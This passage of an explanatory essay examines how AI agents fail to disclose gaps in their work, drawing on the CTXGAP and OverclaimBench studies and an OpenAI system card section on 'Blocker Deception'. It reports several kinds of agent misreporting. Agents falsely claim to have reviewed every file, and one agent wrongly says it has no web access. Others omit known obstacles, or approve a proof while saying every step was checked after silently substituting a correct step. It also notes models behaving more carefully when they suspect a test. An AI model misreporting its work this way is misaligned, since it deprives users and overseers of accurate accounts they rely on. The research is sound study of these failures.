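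False reports that information was unavailable spread through teams. In one task, the agents needed the result of the 2026 World Cup final, and only one of them could reach the web. After its built-in browsing tool failed twice, that agent told a colleague it had no web access, and the team failed the task. In another run, an agent with the same access found the result with a command-line request. Agents did check when the procedure required it. In one software release, the first version of a file failed a required comparison, and the agents approved the release only after a later version matched exactly.

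## Whether agents report the gaps they met

A user learns that something was missing only if the agent reports it. In the payment job, the agent might spend three hours changing 40 files, repairing two unrelated tests and searching unsuccessfully for the new provider's timeout. If its final report lists only the changed files and the passing tests, the company won't know that the 30-second timeout came from a placeholder. An agent that never noticed the gap could write the same report. To find out what an agent left out, researchers have to compare its report with a record of what it did.

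### What the reader of a report can't find out

Xu and colleagues made this comparison in a test called CTXGAP. They used 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source software with hidden tests that check each fix. The agents worked in four stages: they investigated the problem without editing anything, wrote a fix, tested it and reported, and finally assessed the remaining risks. After each stage, the researchers used the full record to extract facts about the state of the work, such as failures, decisions and risks. They turned a sample of these facts into questions, 4,799 of which were usable.

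A model then answered each question from different parts of the record, and a second model graded the answers. The researchers also asked the agent itself the questions, in a separate copy of the session so that they couldn't influence its work.

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent, when asked | 93.6% |
| Reader of the full record | 92.7% |
| Reader of everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
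| Reader of the user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |

The terminal text was about four times as long as the reports and still left out much of what the agent had in its context.

In one task on Django, a framework for building websites, the agent found that sites with certain custom user accounts could crash. If someone changed their password and then visited from another device, the site could return a server error instead of logging them out. The agent's progress reports did not explain this. A reader with the full record identified the trigger in all three attempts, but a reader with only the reports never did.

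Even when the fix worked, readers of the reports scored lower than readers of the full record. At the end of the 30 tasks in which the fix passed the hidden tests, readers of the reports scored 57.1% and readers of the full record scored 91.9%. By then, the agents had been explicitly asked to assess the remaining risks.

A good report leaves out most of what happened, so some of this loss is harmless. To estimate how much, Xu and colleagues had two models label 200 of the questions by whether a supervisor would need the answer. On the 125 scored questions that both models considered relevant, readers of the reports scored 55.3% and readers of the full record scored 91.4%. The loss was nearly as large for facts the models judged relevant as it was overall.

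The number of unreported facts also grew over the course of the work. After the first stage, an average of 9.4 facts could not be recovered from the reports. After the fourth, the average was 22.3, of which 18.9 dated from earlier stages. But the share of information lost was largest after the second stage, when the agent's own score and the score of a reader of its reports differed by 47.2 points. By the fourth stage, the difference had narrowed to 35.9 points.

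### Mentioned, but too vaguely to use

Two people examined 195 of the facts that readers of the reports had failed to recover. They estimated that 55–59% of the lost information was in the reports but in too little detail to answer the question, and that 34–42% was missing entirely. In another Django task, the agent wrote two test scripts, one to capture the settings passed to a database program and one to try the database command with and without a password. It mentioned a fake database test in its report, but a reader could not tell that there were two scripts or what each one did.

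In the payment job, a vague mention might be "timeouts set in line with the existing configuration", which is true but hides the problem.

Adding a bare mention of a fact to the report made no measurable difference to readers' scores, but adding evidence from the record raised them 18.9 points above the scores with a bare mention. The researchers chose that evidence knowing the correct answers, so an ordinary agent writing a fuller report would probably gain less. Rewriting the reports from the full record without making them longer raised scores by about eight points. Better writing therefore recovers some of the lost information, but recovering most of it requires more space or a different choice of what to include. For a missing value, a few words would be enough to give the number the agent used, the file it came from, and the places the agent searched for the real one.

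### What asking directly can recover

Given the 93.6%, a supervisor could probably get nearly all of the information by asking about each particular event, as the questions in CTXGAP did. But the researchers could write those questions only because they had the record. A supervisor who has never heard of the missing timeout has no reason to ask where the 30 seconds came from. The judges of clinical notes had a similar difficulty, and did better when asked about each fact instead of "Is anything missing?"

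When the work ends, a company could put a fixed set of questions to a copy of the session, such as "Which values in your changes have no source in the repository?" Xu and colleagues did not test such general questions. The closest they came was the request to assess risks in the fourth stage, and the reports still left out much of the information after it. Every question they asked also had an answer in the record, so the test can't show how often an agent would invent an obstacle if asked about one that never occurred.

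CTXGAP is mainly evidence about disclosure, because it starts from facts that were already in the agent's context. It doesn't prove that the agents had noticed all of these facts while working, since a pointed question can make a model notice something it had missed. It also can't include a gap that left no trace in the record, such as a contract term the agent never looked for.

### Claims to have read everything

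An agent can also create a gap itself by not reading some of the material it was asked to review. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured whether agents admit this. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of the settings for a company's cloud infrastructure (100 files)
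- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- a check of mathematical proofs before sign-off (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next round of work (519 documents)

Eight commercial models ran in their own developers' harnesses and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, usually 20 times per task. The agents could have done a complete review. The largest task, the proofs, was about 381,000 tokens, or 76% of the smallest context window among the commercial models. The prompt asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their review.

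The researchers counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file appeared in a tool result, whether the main agent or a subagent had opened it. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files. In the remaining 19.6%, the agent acknowledged the gap.

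| Model | Runs covering every file | Incomplete runs: admitted | Not disclosed | Claimed complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17.3% | 18.7% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 9.8% | 56.1% | 34.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
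| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |

Grok rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention the gap. Opus either admitted the gap or falsely claimed that there was none.

Some of these false claims could occur because the agent did not notice the gap. To detect that it skipped 12 of 240 proofs, an agent has to compare the list of files with a long record of its own tool calls, which is much like finding the deleted lines in AbsenceBench. An unopened file produces no error message, unlike the deleted files that led Opus to report being blocked in Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment.

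But overlooking a few files can't be the whole explanation, because agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. An agent that had read so little presumably had clear evidence that its review was incomplete. Whatever the cause, an ordinary program can disprove a claim to have opened every file by comparing the file list with the tool calls, as Smyth and colleagues did.

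These rates don't apply to everyday work. The researchers made the tasks large and scattered the evidence because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mostly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results worse. They also put every run that covered all the files into one category, whatever the agent wrote about it, so the test has no false-alarm rate.

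### Defects that agents never read, and defects they read but did not report

Each task contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off. For every defect, the researchers had registered the exact lines an agent would need to see. Agents reported the defect 83.2% of the time when all of those lines had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% of the time when at least one had not.

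The published counts imply that agents missed about 1,700 of 3,420 chances to report a defect. In roughly 1,360 of those cases, or four in five, the agent had not read all the necessary lines, so a better memory or more candid reporting would not have helped. In the other 340 or so, it had read them and still did not report the defect.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Those that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were harder to detect. Admitting a gap still gives the user a reason to have somebody check the rest.

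To look more closely at one defect in the proofs, Smyth and colleagues gave a model only the defective file and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it corrected the faulty step when restating it and did not mention the change. It had replaced the condition in the file with the stronger one that the standard argument uses.

In a hypothetical example, a proof divides by x after establishing only that x is zero or more. The step is invalid because x could be zero. A reviewer who knows the usual argument might write that the step holds "since x is positive" and so fail to report the error.

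The faulty step was also the only one in the file without a justification. The models that approved the argument still wrote that they had checked it line by line and that every step was justified. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise a familiar argument and reconstruct it from memory instead of checking the text, but they do not claim to have established this.

If they are right, the model read the relevant line and still failed to notice the gap. Asking for a more honest report would do little, since the model may not be aware of a gap to disclose. Distractors can't explain the failure, because the model had only one file to review. The model seems to have filled in what the file lacked from memory, much as a model might substitute a common default for the contractual timeout.

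### Dividing the reading among subagents

Agents can leave fewer files unread by dividing them among subagents. In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required six Claude and GPT models to use subagents in half of the runs and forbade them in the other half. Delegation raised the average share of files covered from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%.

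Among incomplete reviews, 93.8% were misleading with subagents, compared with 80.7% without them, meaning that the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't disclose the gap. But because far fewer reviews were incomplete with subagents, misleading reports fell from 46.0% to 30.5% of all runs. A user would be better off with delegation overall, but would have less reason to trust that the agent will disclose a gap.

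The lead agent may not have known about some of these gaps. It writes the final report from what its subagents tell it, and a subagent can skip a file without mentioning it. If the lead does not notice, the skipped file goes unreported. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

### Obstacles left out of OpenAI's reports

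Training may encourage agents to present unfinished work as finished. If a grader sees only the final message, a confident account of a complete review can score higher than an honest account of a partial one. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. In response, it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the GPT-5.6 models came after this change, yet their reports were misleading in 93.6% of incomplete runs. The training may still have had some effect, since it used impossible tasks rather than long reviews that an agent could have finished.

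The problem persists in newer models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models released in November 2026 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception".

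These results are more about whether models report problems than whether they notice them. The system card's summary, which Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, refers to "known obstacles", so the models had apparently noticed the problems before leaving them out of their reports. They behaved like the reasoning models that recognised a quantity was missing from a maths problem and answered anyway.

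OpenAI also found that added instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. This is consistent with a failure to disclose, because an instruction to report obstacles should help most when the model has already detected one. A company running the same models in another harness would need to supply similar instructions and check for false alarms in runs where nothing went wrong.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated. If it reports obstacles more carefully when it suspects a test, it will omit more of them in ordinary use than OpenAI's tests suggest. Logs from real work would allow a check that doesn't rely on the model's honesty. When the model tries to open a file and fails, this leaves an error, and a harness could attach a list of such errors to every report. The list would not include the missing payment timeout, because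 its absence causes no error.
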